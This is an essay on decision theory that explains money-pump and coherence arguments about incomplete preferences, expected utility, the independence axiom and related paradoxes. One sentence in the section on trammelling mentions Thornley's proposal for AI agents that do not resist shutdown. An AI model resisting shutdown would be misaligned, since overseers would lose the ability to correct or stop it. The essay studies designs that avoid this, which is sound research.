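This precaution protects her from Chang's pump, but not from every loss. Suppose she must visit one of two travel agents. The first offers Austin for free or Boston for a dollar, and the second offers Boston for free or Austin for a dollar. At either agent she may pick the trip that costs a dollar, although it is free at the other agent. Gustafsson discusses a decision problem of this form, which he credits to Peter Hammond, but he doesn't rely on it because nothing forces her to pay.

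He instead constructs a series in which the precaution itself makes her pay. She holds $A$, and accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin for one dollar | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Austin for two dollars | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Boston for free | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Boston for one dollar | Austin for free |

At the last offer she might choose either option. She would therefore accept the third offer, which gives her Boston for free, because refusing could lead to Boston for a dollar and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to Boston for free. The second offer is then effectively a choice between Austin for two dollars and Boston for free, and she might choose either. So she accepts the first offer, which gives her Austin for a dollar, because refusing could lead to Austin for two dollars and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to Austin for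 a dollar. She pays that dollar although she could have kept Austin for free by refusing every offer.

For preferences with gaps, Gustafsson needs to assume no more about the agent staying rational than he does in his money pump for circular preferences. But he also assumes that if a gap between two options remains when one is made slightly worse, it remains when the other is made slightly worse instead.

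One can accept that the series of swaps is irrational but deny that any single swap is. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested thinking of the prizewinner as undecided between two complete rankings, one with Boston at the top and one with Boston at the bottom. The first ranking supports swapping Austin for Boston, and the second supports paying a dollar to swap back, so each swap would be permissible. The series would still be irrational, because neither ranking supports both swaps. Gustafsson replies that a prohibition on a series is useless unless it rules out some choice at some moment, because people can only choose at particular moments.

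One could also resist the argument by supposing that she is certain to keep Boston once she has it, perhaps because she always breaks such ties in favour of what she already has. The precaution then seems pointless. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to choose, and that it could be blocked only if breaking her habit were irrational, which separability rules out. But this reply concerns whether her first swap is rational. If she keeps Boston, she hasn't paid for anything, and the criterion of waste gives her no reason to refuse the first swap.

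### Remembering what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that protects agents with gaps in their preferences: don't choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. After swapping Austin for Boston, the prizewinner refuses to pay a dollar to swap back, because she has already turned down Austin for free. If she visits the travel agent who has Austin for free, she won't pay a dollar for Boston there, because she has turned down free Boston at the other agent.

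The rule also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose that she turns down $X$ to choose between $Y$ and $Z$, and that the rule then excludes $Y$ because she prefers $X$ to $Y$. She must therefore take $Z$, which would go against her preferences only if she preferred $Y$ to $Z$. But then she would also prefer $X$ to $Z$, and she wouldn't have turned down $X$ for two options she liked less. The same reasoning extends to longer series.

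The assumption about foresight is necessary. If the trip to Boston is unexpectedly cancelled and she must choose between Austin for one dollar and Austin for two, the rule excludes both options, because she likes each less than the free trip she gave up.

In Gustafsson's four offers, Thornley's rule removes her reason to pay. If she has refused free Boston, she won't pay a dollar for it, so she keeps Austin at the last offer. If she has refused Austin for one dollar, she won't take it for two. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to a free trip to one of the cities, and neither is worse than paying a dollar for Austin. But the rule doesn't strictly require her to refuse that offer, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. To rule out accepting it, she must compare whole plans.

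Sami Petersen gave a rule that does so in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even where its preferences would have allowed it to. An invulnerable agent is both. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps:

1. List the plans still available and remove any plan that you like less than another. Also remove any plan that you like exactly as much as one you have removed, and repeat.
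2. If several plans remain, don't follow one that was less choiceworthy at an earlier point than another that remains.

At the start of Chang's series, the plan that ends with Austin for a dollar fails the first step, because she could keep Austin for free. The plan that ends with Boston passes. Once she has swapped, only these two results are available and she hasn't ranked them, so both pass the first step. The second step then rules out paying, because keeping Boston was acceptable at the start and paying wasn't.

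Petersen doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, only that no cycle of options, each liked at least as much as the next, contains a strict preference. This condition holds exactly when one could extend the preferences to a complete and transitive ranking. An agent that meets it is safe from forcing pumps under certainty, even if it considers each offer in isolation. If the agent also uses Petersen's rule and knows the finite set of plans open to it, it never ends up with a result it likes less than another it could have had. The plans it finds acceptable at the start are also the ones it finds acceptable later, as long as it can still carry them out.

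Petersen proves that the agent's plans stay consistent in this way under uncertainty if its preferences between plans don't change as it goes along and it evaluates a plan by what the plan prescribes in each contingency. For an agent that picks an acceptable plan at each point without predicting its later choices, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption for an agent that uses backward induction together with the rule.

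The drawback is that choices then depend on the past. Suppose that two people each hold a ticket to Boston and have the prizewinner's preferences. One won it, and the other swapped a free ticket to Austin for it. A trader offers each of them Austin for a dollar. The first may accept, but the second must refuse, although both now have the same options and the same preferences. This violates separability. Gustafsson calls the second person's lost trip to Austin a sunk cost and sees no reason why it should matter to her now. But she gives up much less than the resolute diner, who had to keep mushroom when she preferred pineapple. The ticket holder has no preference between keeping Boston and paying a dollar for Austin, so the past only affects a choice that her preferences don't settle.

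### Gains she could have had

One way to avoid ever paying for a swap is to refuse every swap between unranked options. Suppose a trader will give the prizewinner a dollar to swap Austin for Boston, and then another dollar to swap back. She hasn't ranked Austin against Boston plus a dollar, so under this policy she refuses and keeps Austin. Nobody has exploited her, but accepting both swaps would have left her with Austin and two dollars, which she prefers to Austin alone.

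This is the other kind of inefficiency, turning down free money. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent it, because the only offer she has turned down is Boston with a dollar, and she doesn't prefer that offer to Austin.

An agent that compares whole plans escapes the loss. The prizewinner's three possible results are Austin, Boston with a dollar, and Austin with two dollars. Petersen's rule excludes Austin with no money because she prefers Austin with two dollars. She must therefore accept the first swap, even though she doesn't prefer Boston with a dollar to what she has. After that she may stop in Boston or swap back. If she stops, she has a dollar less than if she had swapped back, but she hasn't ranked Boston with a dollar against Austin with two.

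This depends on her knowing about the second offer. If there were only an even chance that the trader would let her swap back, accepting the first swap might leave her in Boston with a dollar, which she doesn't prefer to Austin, so she could refuse the first swap without giving up a sure gain. If she has never thought of the second offer, she may refuse the first and later learn that she missed two dollars. That is a failure of foresight, which a complete ranking wouldn't always have prevented.

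### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* interprets gaps in the way that causes this trouble. Wentworth reads "no preference" as a preference for staying put, and compares the agent to a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee would trade a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, but it would never swap one topping for the other. Each member has a utility function and a veto. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences, and that it can't be exploited and doesn't waste resources.

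Wentworth was partly interested in systems whose preferences depend on how they got where they are. For example, you might prefer New York to Boston if you have just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if you have come from Philadelphia. The apparent inconsistency disappears if "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" are treated as two different states. You can't move directly from one to the other, so you never have to rank them. His main example is a financial market. The distribution of wealth among the traders affects how the market responds to an offer, and no trader will agree to give wealth away.

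Four years later, Wentworth withdrew the claim that such systems need not follow dominated strategies. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with convincing him. In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and each can veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is David's favorite of the three and John's least favorite. John therefore vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each agrees in advance to allow the swap he would otherwise veto, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

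In a simpler case, an agent has two internal evaluators, each with its own utility function. A fair coin decides which of two swaps a trader will offer. The first swap is worth 3 to the first evaluator and −1 to the second, and the second swap reverses these values. The table shows each policy's expected value before the coin lands.

| Policy | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 0 | 0 |
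| Accept only the first | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |

The agent gets nothing if each evaluator vetoes whatever it dislikes, but each evaluator gains 1 on average if they agree in advance to accept either swap. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has a reason to commit to more complete preferences, or to modify itself to have them.

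When one swap is much more common than the other, an agreement to accept both may not work. Suppose the trader offers the first swap nine times in ten. Accepting both would be worth 2.6 on average to the first evaluator and −0.6 to the second, who would refuse the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If the agent always accepts the rare swap but accepts the common one with probability $\tfrac{1}{9}$, both evaluators gain on average, since the first gets $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ and the second gets $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$.

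They argue that such an improvement is possible whenever the agent prefers one option to another and hasn't ranked a third against either. The prizewinner's preferences have this form. They also show that if an agent's preferences don't have this form and contain no circles, a utility function fits them once the remaining gaps are counted as ties. They summarize the result as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

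The coin example supports a weaker claim. Vetoing both swaps isn't dominated in the sense of being worse however the coin lands. Either way, accepting leaves one evaluator with −1 instead of 0, so the agent doesn't prefer the result to what it had. The vetoes are wasteful only if each evaluator averages over the coin, as in Nau's representation, and both expect the same offers. If the first evaluator thought the chance of the first swap was only one in five, it would expect to lose 0.2 by agreeing to both. Wentworth and Lorell list differing beliefs among the weak points of their argument, though they note that the evaluators might then gain by betting with each other.

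They also admit that their agent is oddly inconsistent, because it plans ahead when it makes the agreement but considers only the current swap when it trades. An agent that always planned ahead would need no agreement. It would compare the four policies at the start and reject vetoing both swaps, because both evaluators prefer accepting both. This is roughly how Petersen answers them. A gap doesn't oblige an agent to refuse a swap, and an agent that may swap between options it has no preference between can get these gains with the preferences it already has. It still hasn't ranked the other three policies, since each gives one evaluator more and the other less.

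### Whether the gaps survive

Wentworth and Lorell can reply that each of these three policies is consistent with maximizing a single utility function. Let the first evaluator's score have weight $w$ and the second's have weight $1 - w$. The first swap raises the weighted total if $3w - (1 - w) > 0$, or $w > 1/4$, and the second raises it if $w < 3/4$. Accepting both swaps is therefore optimal for any weight between these values. Accepting only the first is optimal when $w$ is above $3/4$, and accepting only the second is optimal when $w$ is below $1/4$. No weight makes it optimal to veto both. In this example, the policies that avoid waste are exactly those that are optimal under some complete ranking. On this view, the agent has in effect completed its preferences by choosing a policy.

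Petersen calls this worry trammelling and, in a passage written with Eric Chen, answers it by distinguishing what an agent may choose, must choose and does choose. A mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but it was free to go to the water, and its choice doesn't mean that it prefers hay.

The difference can show in behaviour. Suppose that on Monday the prizewinner chooses Boston without a dollar over Austin with a dollar, and on Tuesday she chooses Austin with a dollar over Boston with a dollar. No complete ranking that always favours more money fits both choices, so they reveal the gap. Such a ranking would have to put Boston without a dollar at least as high as Austin with a dollar, and Austin with a dollar at least as high as Boston with a dollar. It would then put Boston without a dollar at least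 as high as Boston with one, which contradicts favouring more money.

Her choices may also have cost her a dollar. If she gets both trips and doesn't care about their order, she now has Austin, Boston and one dollar. She could have had both trips and two dollars by taking Austin on Monday and Boston on Tuesday. If she had planned both days together, Petersen's rule would have excluded the pattern that revealed her gap, which was the only wasteful plan of the four. Each of the other three plans fits some complete ranking.

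This doesn't follow if the two choices never add up to a single outcome. Suppose that a coin decides whether she faces only Monday's choice or only Tuesday's. Her policy gives her an even chance of Boston or of Austin with a dollar. The opposite policy looks better, because it gives her the same chance of Austin with a dollar but replaces Boston with Boston and a dollar. Yet whichever day comes up, she hasn't ranked the two policies' outcomes against each other. *Stochastic Dominance*, the principle that you must prefer one gamble to another if it offers outcomes you prefer with the same chances, rules out her policy. A rival principle, *Statewise Maximality*, permits it, because it can't lead to an outcome that she likes less than the one the opposite policy would have given her. Francis and Gustafsson defend the first principle against the second in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete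 Preferences* (2025). If they are right, planning can remove the visible signs of a gap even where the agent makes only one choice. It still leaves her free to adopt a policy that favours Austin or one that favours Boston.

Offers that she never considered can restrict this freedom. Suppose that she gives up Austin for Boston, and someone then unexpectedly offers to let her swap back for a dollar. To avoid a dominated result, she must refuse, so she reliably keeps Boston even though she hasn't ranked the two cities. Petersen counts this as trammelling but shows that it has limits. Suppose the options are sorted into classes so that she can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. However many surprise offers she gets, she may still choose freely among the best options from each class, which leaves her at least one option per class. The proof assumes that her preferences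 are transitive, that chance plays no part, and that if she can compare $X$ with $Y$ and $Y$ with $Z$, she can compare $X$ with $Z$.

Ordinary gaps don't meet this last condition. The prizewinner can't compare Austin with Boston, but she can compare Austin with Austin plus a thousand dollars, and she would surely take Austin with the money over Boston. The limit applies only to gaps that no improvement can close. Thornley's proposal for AI agents that don't resist shutdown has such gaps. In its 2025 version, an agent has preferences only between possible lives of the same length.

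## Trade-offs and risk

An agent whose preferences are complete and not circular can rank outcomes from best to worst. But a ranking alone doesn't determine how much of one good thing the agent should give up for another, or how much risk it should take. Yudkowsky argues that avoiding waste determines much of this too, because an efficient agent must behave as if it assigned consistent relative values to things and consistent probabilities to events.

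### A price for a life

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses the example of Robert, a hospital administrator from an experiment published in 2000. Most subjects were angry that Robert would even consider whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs, though spending on those needs might also save lives. In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has $100 million. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, the transplant costs $1 million and saves 1, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100. Suppose that Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible.

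If Robert funds one option at $c$ dollars per life and rejects another at a lower price of $d$ dollars per life, he could save more lives by moving money from the first to the second. Moving $m$ dollars would lose $m/c$ lives and save $m/d$, which is more. So if no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, every option he funds must cost no more per life than any option he rejects. Any price between the most expensive life he pays to save and the cheapest he turns down is then consistent with all his decisions. If those cost $500,000 and $600,000, his decisions fit a value of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000. He may never have thought of a price, and he still doesn't value money for its own sake, because the price reflects the lives that each dollar could have saved elsewhere.

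This argument assumes that Robert can move small sums around. Suppose he has $4 million left, too little for a programme that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he buys one that saves 8 lives for $4 million. He has paid $500,000 per life while turning down lives at about $333,000, and no single price fits both decisions. Yudkowsky acknowledges such cases, but says that Robert is still doing what someone with a consistent price would do, which is to buy the best options he can afford. That isn't always true. Suppose Robert has $10 million and can choose among one programme that saves 13 lives for $6 million and two that each save 10 lives for $5 million. If he starts with the lowest price per life, he buys the $6 million programme, can't afford either of the others and saves 13 people. He should buy the two $5 million programmes and save 20. He then wastes nothing, although no price fits his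 choice. If he could fund part of a programme, he could save 21 people by buying the $6 million programme and four-fifths of another, and a price of $500,000 per life would fit.

The argument also works if Robert cares separately about children and old people and nobody knows how he compares them. If he gives up saving 8 old people to save 2 children in one ward, and gives up saving 1 child to save 2 old people in each of two other wards, he is making the same mistake Alice made with her fruit. Reversing all three decisions would save just as many children and 4 more old people.

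### States of the world as goods

One can treat uncertainty the same way. Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the coming season will be wet or dry, and can plant one of three crops. The table shows how many sacks she would harvest.

| Crop | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 |
| Cassava | 4 | 4 |

Food in a wet season and food in a dry season are two goods, like the lives of children and the lives of old people, and each crop gives her a different combination. None of the crops dominates another, but cassava is never the best choice on average, whatever the chance of a wet season. If that chance is $p$, rice yields $10p$ sacks on average and millet yields $10(1-p)$. These averages add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

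Whether she wastes anything by planting cassava depends on what else she can do. If she can plant half her field with rice and half with millet, she gets 5 sacks in either season, so planting only cassava is dominated. If she must plant a single crop, she can toss a fair coin to choose between rice and millet. She then gets 5 sacks on average in either season, but half the time she gets none. Someone who would starve without a harvest has a good reason to plant cassava instead.

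Suppose that the numbers are utilities rather than sacks, and that the farmer judges any gamble with known chances by its average utility. The numbers then already include her fear of starving. The coin toss is worth 5 to her in either season, and cassava is worth only 4.

This is the idea behind the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility, though he admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Wald considered rules that prescribe an action for each observation one might make. Each action has a numerical loss in each state of the world. A rule's *risk* in a state is its average loss there, over the observations the state might produce and any coin tosses the rule uses. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least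 one. It is *Bayes* if, for some set of probabilities for the states, called a prior, no other rule has a lower average risk. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either Bayes or a limit of Bayes rules.

With two states, one can see why by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its average utilities in the two states. Since the agent can toss a coin to choose between any two rules, every point on the line between two available points is also available, so the available points form a shape without dents. If a rule is admissible, no available point is better in one state without being worse in the other. Some straight line through the rule's point therefore has the whole shape on one side and all the better points on the other. Its equation has the form $px + (1-p)y = k$, and $p$ must be between 0 and 1, since otherwise some of the better points would fall on the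 wrong side. The weights $p$ and $1-p$ are the probabilities, and $k$ is the highest average utility that any available rule achieves with them. Cassava is in a dent between rice and millet, which the coin toss fills, just as funding part of a programme did for Robert.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves a version in which the set of states is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the risk of every rule varies continuously with the state, and the set of achievable risks includes its own lower boundary. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) calls Wald's original conditions "quite strong" and adds that the Bayes rules generally don't form a complete class when the set of states isn't compact. For example, suppose you must estimate the centre of a bell curve from one measurement,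 the centre could be anywhere, and your loss is the squared error. Guessing the measured value is admissible, but it isn't the best rule for any prior, only the limit of the best rules for wider and wider priors. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) includes such limits in its statement of the theorem.

The converse isn't quite true either. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that a Bayes rule may be dominated. Suppose two crops both yield 10 in a wet season, but in a dry season one yields 5 and the other 0. A farmer who is certain of a wet season has no reason to prefer the first. With finitely many states, she can avoid choosing a dominated option by giving every state some positive probability.

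Even where the theorem applies, avoiding dominated rules may exclude very little. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policymaker who must decide from a study's results whether to introduce a treatment. If enough data would reveal the treatment's effect, a 1956 result shows that every rule is dominated except those that introduce the treatment when the study's estimate exceeds some cut-off. But in the problems the paper analyses, even unlimited data would leave the effect uncertain, and no rule is dominated, however eccentric it looks.

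Wald's theorem also assumes that losses are numerical, which requires the agent to have a complete ranking already, and that losses should be averaged over known chances. From these assumptions it derives probabilities for states whose chances are unknown. So the theorem can explain why the farmer should act as if a wet season had some definite probability, but not why she should judge a coin toss by its average loss.

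### Tickets on a coin

One can also use bets to argue for probabilities, as with the person who paid 51 cents for each of two bets that together paid a dollar. If you think a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails, you will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails, and lose 30 cents either way. If your prices add to less than a dollar, a trader can make you lose by buying the tickets from you instead. At 40 and 50 cents, he buys both for 90 cents, and you have to pay him a dollar.

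Yudkowsky works through a similar example with conditional bets. Suppose you price a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains at 60 cents. You price a second ticket at 70 cents, which pays a dollar if it rains and a match is cancelled, and refunds your money if it doesn't rain. You price a third ticket, which pays a dollar if it rains and the match is cancelled but offers no refund, at only 20 cents, when it should be $0.6 \times 0.7$, or 42 cents. A trader sells you ten each of the 60-cent and 70-cent tickets and buys ten of the 20-cent tickets from you. If it stays dry, you lose $6 on the 60-cent tickets and keep the $2 the trader paid you, so you lose $4 overall. If it rains, you lose $1 overall whether or not the match is cancelled. You set all these prices at the same time, so the example doesn't show how to change your beliefs once it starts raining.

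These Dutch books assume that you will buy and sell at the same price, that a dollar always matters equally to you, and that you price each ticket without regard to the others. Yudkowsky thinks newcomers would be right to question these assumptions. He notes that a real bookmaker needs a gap between buying and selling prices to protect himself from customers who know more than he does. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that you prefer more apples to fewer.

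The assumption that you price the tickets separately matters most here, because hardly anybody who saw the heads and tails tickets side by side would pay $1.30 for a certain dollar. Now suppose you will pay at most 40 cents for either ticket and won't sell either for less than 60. No single probability of heads fits these prices, yet a trader can't make you lose for sure, because he could sell you both tickets for at most 80 cents or buy both from you for at least $1.20. But if someone offers you both tickets at 45 cents each and you consider them one at a time, you turn down a certain gain of 10 cents. You avoid this by considering them together, as the prizewinner did by comparing whole plans.

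### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed the question that Wald's theorem leaves open, which is why anyone should judge gambles by their average utility. They assumed that the probabilities are known. Let $pX + (1-p)Z$ be a lottery that gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise, where $X$ and $Z$ may themselves be lotteries. In the standard modern version, there are four axioms:

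- *Completeness* and *transitivity* hold for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes.
- *Independence*: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then there are probabilities $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function $u$ such that

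$$X \succsim Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability that $X$ gives outcome $o$.

When there is a best and a worst outcome, we can find $u$ by giving the best the number 1 and the worst the number 0. For any outcome in between, continuity and the other axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent between it and some lottery over the best and the worst. The outcome's number is the chance of the best in that lottery. If the best outcome is five million dollars, the worst is nothing, and the agent is indifferent between a sure million and a 70 per cent chance of five million, the million gets the number 0.7. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of the best outcome. This reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's average utility.

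These numbers carry more information than the ones that rank pizzas or cities. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay that argues for dropping the axiom, warns against confusing the two kinds of utility. If a function only has to rank sure outcomes, squaring all its positive numbers leaves the ranking the same. But squaring the 0.7 in the example would describe a different person, one who would give up the sure million for any chance of five million above 49 per cent. You can only add a constant to all the numbers in a von Neumann–Morgenstern function, or multiply them all by a positive constant, if it is to describe the same preferences.

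The theorem shows that an agent who violates one of its axioms has no function of this kind, but it doesn't show that the agent will lose anything as a result. The axioms don't involve money, trades or time. Thornley stresses this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), where he distinguishes such theorems from money-pump arguments, which depend on substantive assumptions that might well be false. Linking the theorem to waste requires a separate money pump for each axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's pumps build on one another. His argument for transitivity relies on completeness, his argument for independence in its standard form relies on both, and his argument for continuity relies on all three. If preferences may be incomplete, these three arguments lose a premise.

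Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem in 1954. Without assuming any probabilities, he derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. Thornley points out that this theorem, too, is about which preferences can be represented. Daniel Ellsberg's urn (1961) is the best-known challenge to it. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes up than if a black one does, but would rather win on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, anyone who is averse or attracted to unknown chances can be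 money-pumped.

### The million-dollar ticket

The independence axiom has attracted the most criticism. Suppose you prefer a sure million dollars to a 10/11 chance of five million, because you don't want to risk ending up with nothing. Now suppose you have only an 11 per cent chance of receiving the option you choose, so the choice is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. You will probably get nothing either way, and the two chances look much the same, so you may well prefer the larger prize.

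No von Neumann–Morgenstern function fits both preferences. To prefer the sure million, you would need

$$u(1\text{M}) > \tfrac{10}{11}\,u(5\text{M}) + \tfrac{1}{11}\,u(0).$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.11 and adding $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.11\,u(1\text{M}) + 0.89\,u(0) > 0.10\,u(5\text{M}) + 0.90\,u(0),$$

so you would also have to prefer the 11 per cent chance of a million.

Yudkowsky shows how someone could exploit a similar pair of preferences, and his scheme also works on yours. You hold a ticket that pays a million dollars if a ball drawn from a bag is white, which has an 11 per cent chance. Before the draw, a trader offers, for a cent, to change the prize to a 10/11 chance of five million. That turns your 11 per cent chance of one million into a 10 per cent chance of five million, which you prefer, so you pay. If the ball is white, you would rather have the sure million than the 10/11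 chance of five million, so you pay the trader another cent to switch back.

| Ball | If you refuse both offers | If you accept every offer |
|---|---|---|
| White (11%) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 less two cents |
| Any other (89%) | Nothing | A loss of one cent |

You end up poorer in every case than if you had kept your original ticket.

If you know about both offers, you can avoid this by backward induction. You can tell that you would switch back after a white ball, so paying the first cent would gain you nothing and could lead you to pay a second. You therefore refuse the first offer and keep your ticket.

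Gustafsson therefore uses a series of offers in which you pay because you foresee what you would do later. You start with the 10/11 chance of five million if the ball is white. The trader offers to leave you alone for a cent. If you refuse and the ball is white, he will offer you a sure million for your gamble. You would accept, so refusing now gives you an 11 per cent chance of one million. You prefer your 10 per cent chance of five million, so you pay the cent, although you could have kept the same chance for free by refusing both offers.

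In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais posed two choices. The first was between a sure million and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people choose the sure million in the first and the chance of five million in the second. We can't tell from these choices alone how they would compare a sure million with a 10/11 chance of five million, but if they prefer either one to the other, they violate independence.

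For these preferences, Gustafsson adapts an argument by Howard Raiffa. A fair coin decides which prospect you get. On heads you get the 11 per cent chance of a million, and on tails you get Allais's three-prize lottery. After the toss, the trader will let you swap, for two cents, to the other option in the relevant pair. You would accept either swap. But your overall chances before the toss are the same whether or not you plan to swap: 5 per cent for five million, 50 per cent for one million and 45 per cent for nothing. Swapping would only make you two cents poorer. So if the trader offers to go away for one cent before the toss, you accept, and are a cent poorer in every case than if you had refused every offer. The argument needs only the premise that a prospect is worse if it gives the same chances of slightly worse prizes. Even the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's pattern,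 accepts a stronger principle.

### Consistency without averages

*On The Independence Axiom* traces the strongest case for the axiom to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that independence follows from two assumptions about choices over time: that you carry out the plans you make, and that your choice at each point depends only on what you can still reach (Gustafsson's separability premise). An agent that violates independence must give up one of these assumptions. The essay at first claimed that predicting your own later choices was enough to protect you from money pumps, but its author accepted Thornley's correction that it isn't.

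The remaining option is to give up separability. McClennen's resolute chooser decides to keep the chance of five million, refuses to pay the trader, and refuses the sure million if the ball is white, so she loses nothing. Gustafsson objects, as he did with the diner, that she acts against her preference when she turns down the million. McClennen suggested in 1997 that she might also prefer to be steadfast, but Gustafsson thinks this would only redescribe the outcomes.

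The economist Mark Machina questioned whether she acts against her preference at all, since she may feel differently about the gamble after the white ball than if someone had offered her the same choice without the earlier draw. In his 1989 example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. If only the options still open mattered, the mother should now want to toss the coin again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance. Similarly, someone who has already run an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing might still prefer the gamble after the white ball is drawn.

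Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Once the outcomes include how the treat was assigned, she doesn't need to look back at options she has lost. One could likewise distinguish "nothing" from "nothing, after giving up a sure million" in Allais's prizes. Yudkowsky allows that people may value the feeling of certainty, but he doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a likely extra four million.

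You can also rank whole lotteries without redescribing the prizes. In Buchak's theory, you start with the utility of the worst prize and add each improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose the function squares the chance, and that nothing, one million and five million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. The sure million has a value of 1 and Allais's three-prize lottery has a value of $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.10^2 \times 1 = 0.9901$, so you take the sure million. The 11 per cent chance of one million has a value of $0.11^2 \times 1 = 0.0121$ and the 10 per cent chance of five million has a value of $0.10^2 \times 2 = 0.02$, so you take the chance of five million.

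This ranking is complete and transitive, and when two lotteries have the same chances, it puts the one with better prizes higher. An agent that knows its decision problem, picks the plan with the highest score and keeps to it will never carry out a dominated plan. Yet the score it gives a lottery isn't a probability-weighted average over the prizes. So avoiding waste doesn't require an agent to maximize expected utility unless we also assume it treats each later choice as a fresh one.

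### The couple who might move to California

*On Money-Pump Arguments* cites a counterexample by Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that violating independence can be positively reasonable. A husband and wife are deciding where to live. He prefers Boston to Atlanta more strongly than she prefers Atlanta to Boston, so they would choose Boston. They then learn that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which would be wonderful for him and no better than Boston for her. They plan to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. They prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but prefer Atlanta as the fallback when they have an 80 per cent chance of California.

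Garrabrant's couple multiply their average utilities for each option and choose the one with the highest product, which protects whichever partner would otherwise get little.

| Option | Husband | Wife | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| California | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.48 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |

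Suppose he doesn't get the job and someone offers to change the couple's destination from Atlanta to Boston for a cent. They refuse, because they chose Atlanta in return for his good chance of California, and that deal was fair even though the chance came to nothing. So they lose nothing. Garrabrant calls this way of choosing *updateless*, because the couple still care about possibilities that their observations have ruled out. He thinks every argument he knows of for utility functions assumes that one stops caring about such possibilities.

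Updatelessness doesn't by itself favour the couple's plan. An agent that chose the policy with the highest expected utility at the outset and kept to it would be updateless and still satisfy independence. The couple violate the axiom because they care about fairness. One reply is that they should include this concern in the outcomes, by distinguishing "Atlanta after he missed the job" from "Atlanta when there was no job". With the numbers above, however, they would still choose Boston if his chance of the job had been less than 1 in 18. The outcomes would therefore have to include his chance of getting the job as well as the fact that he missed it.

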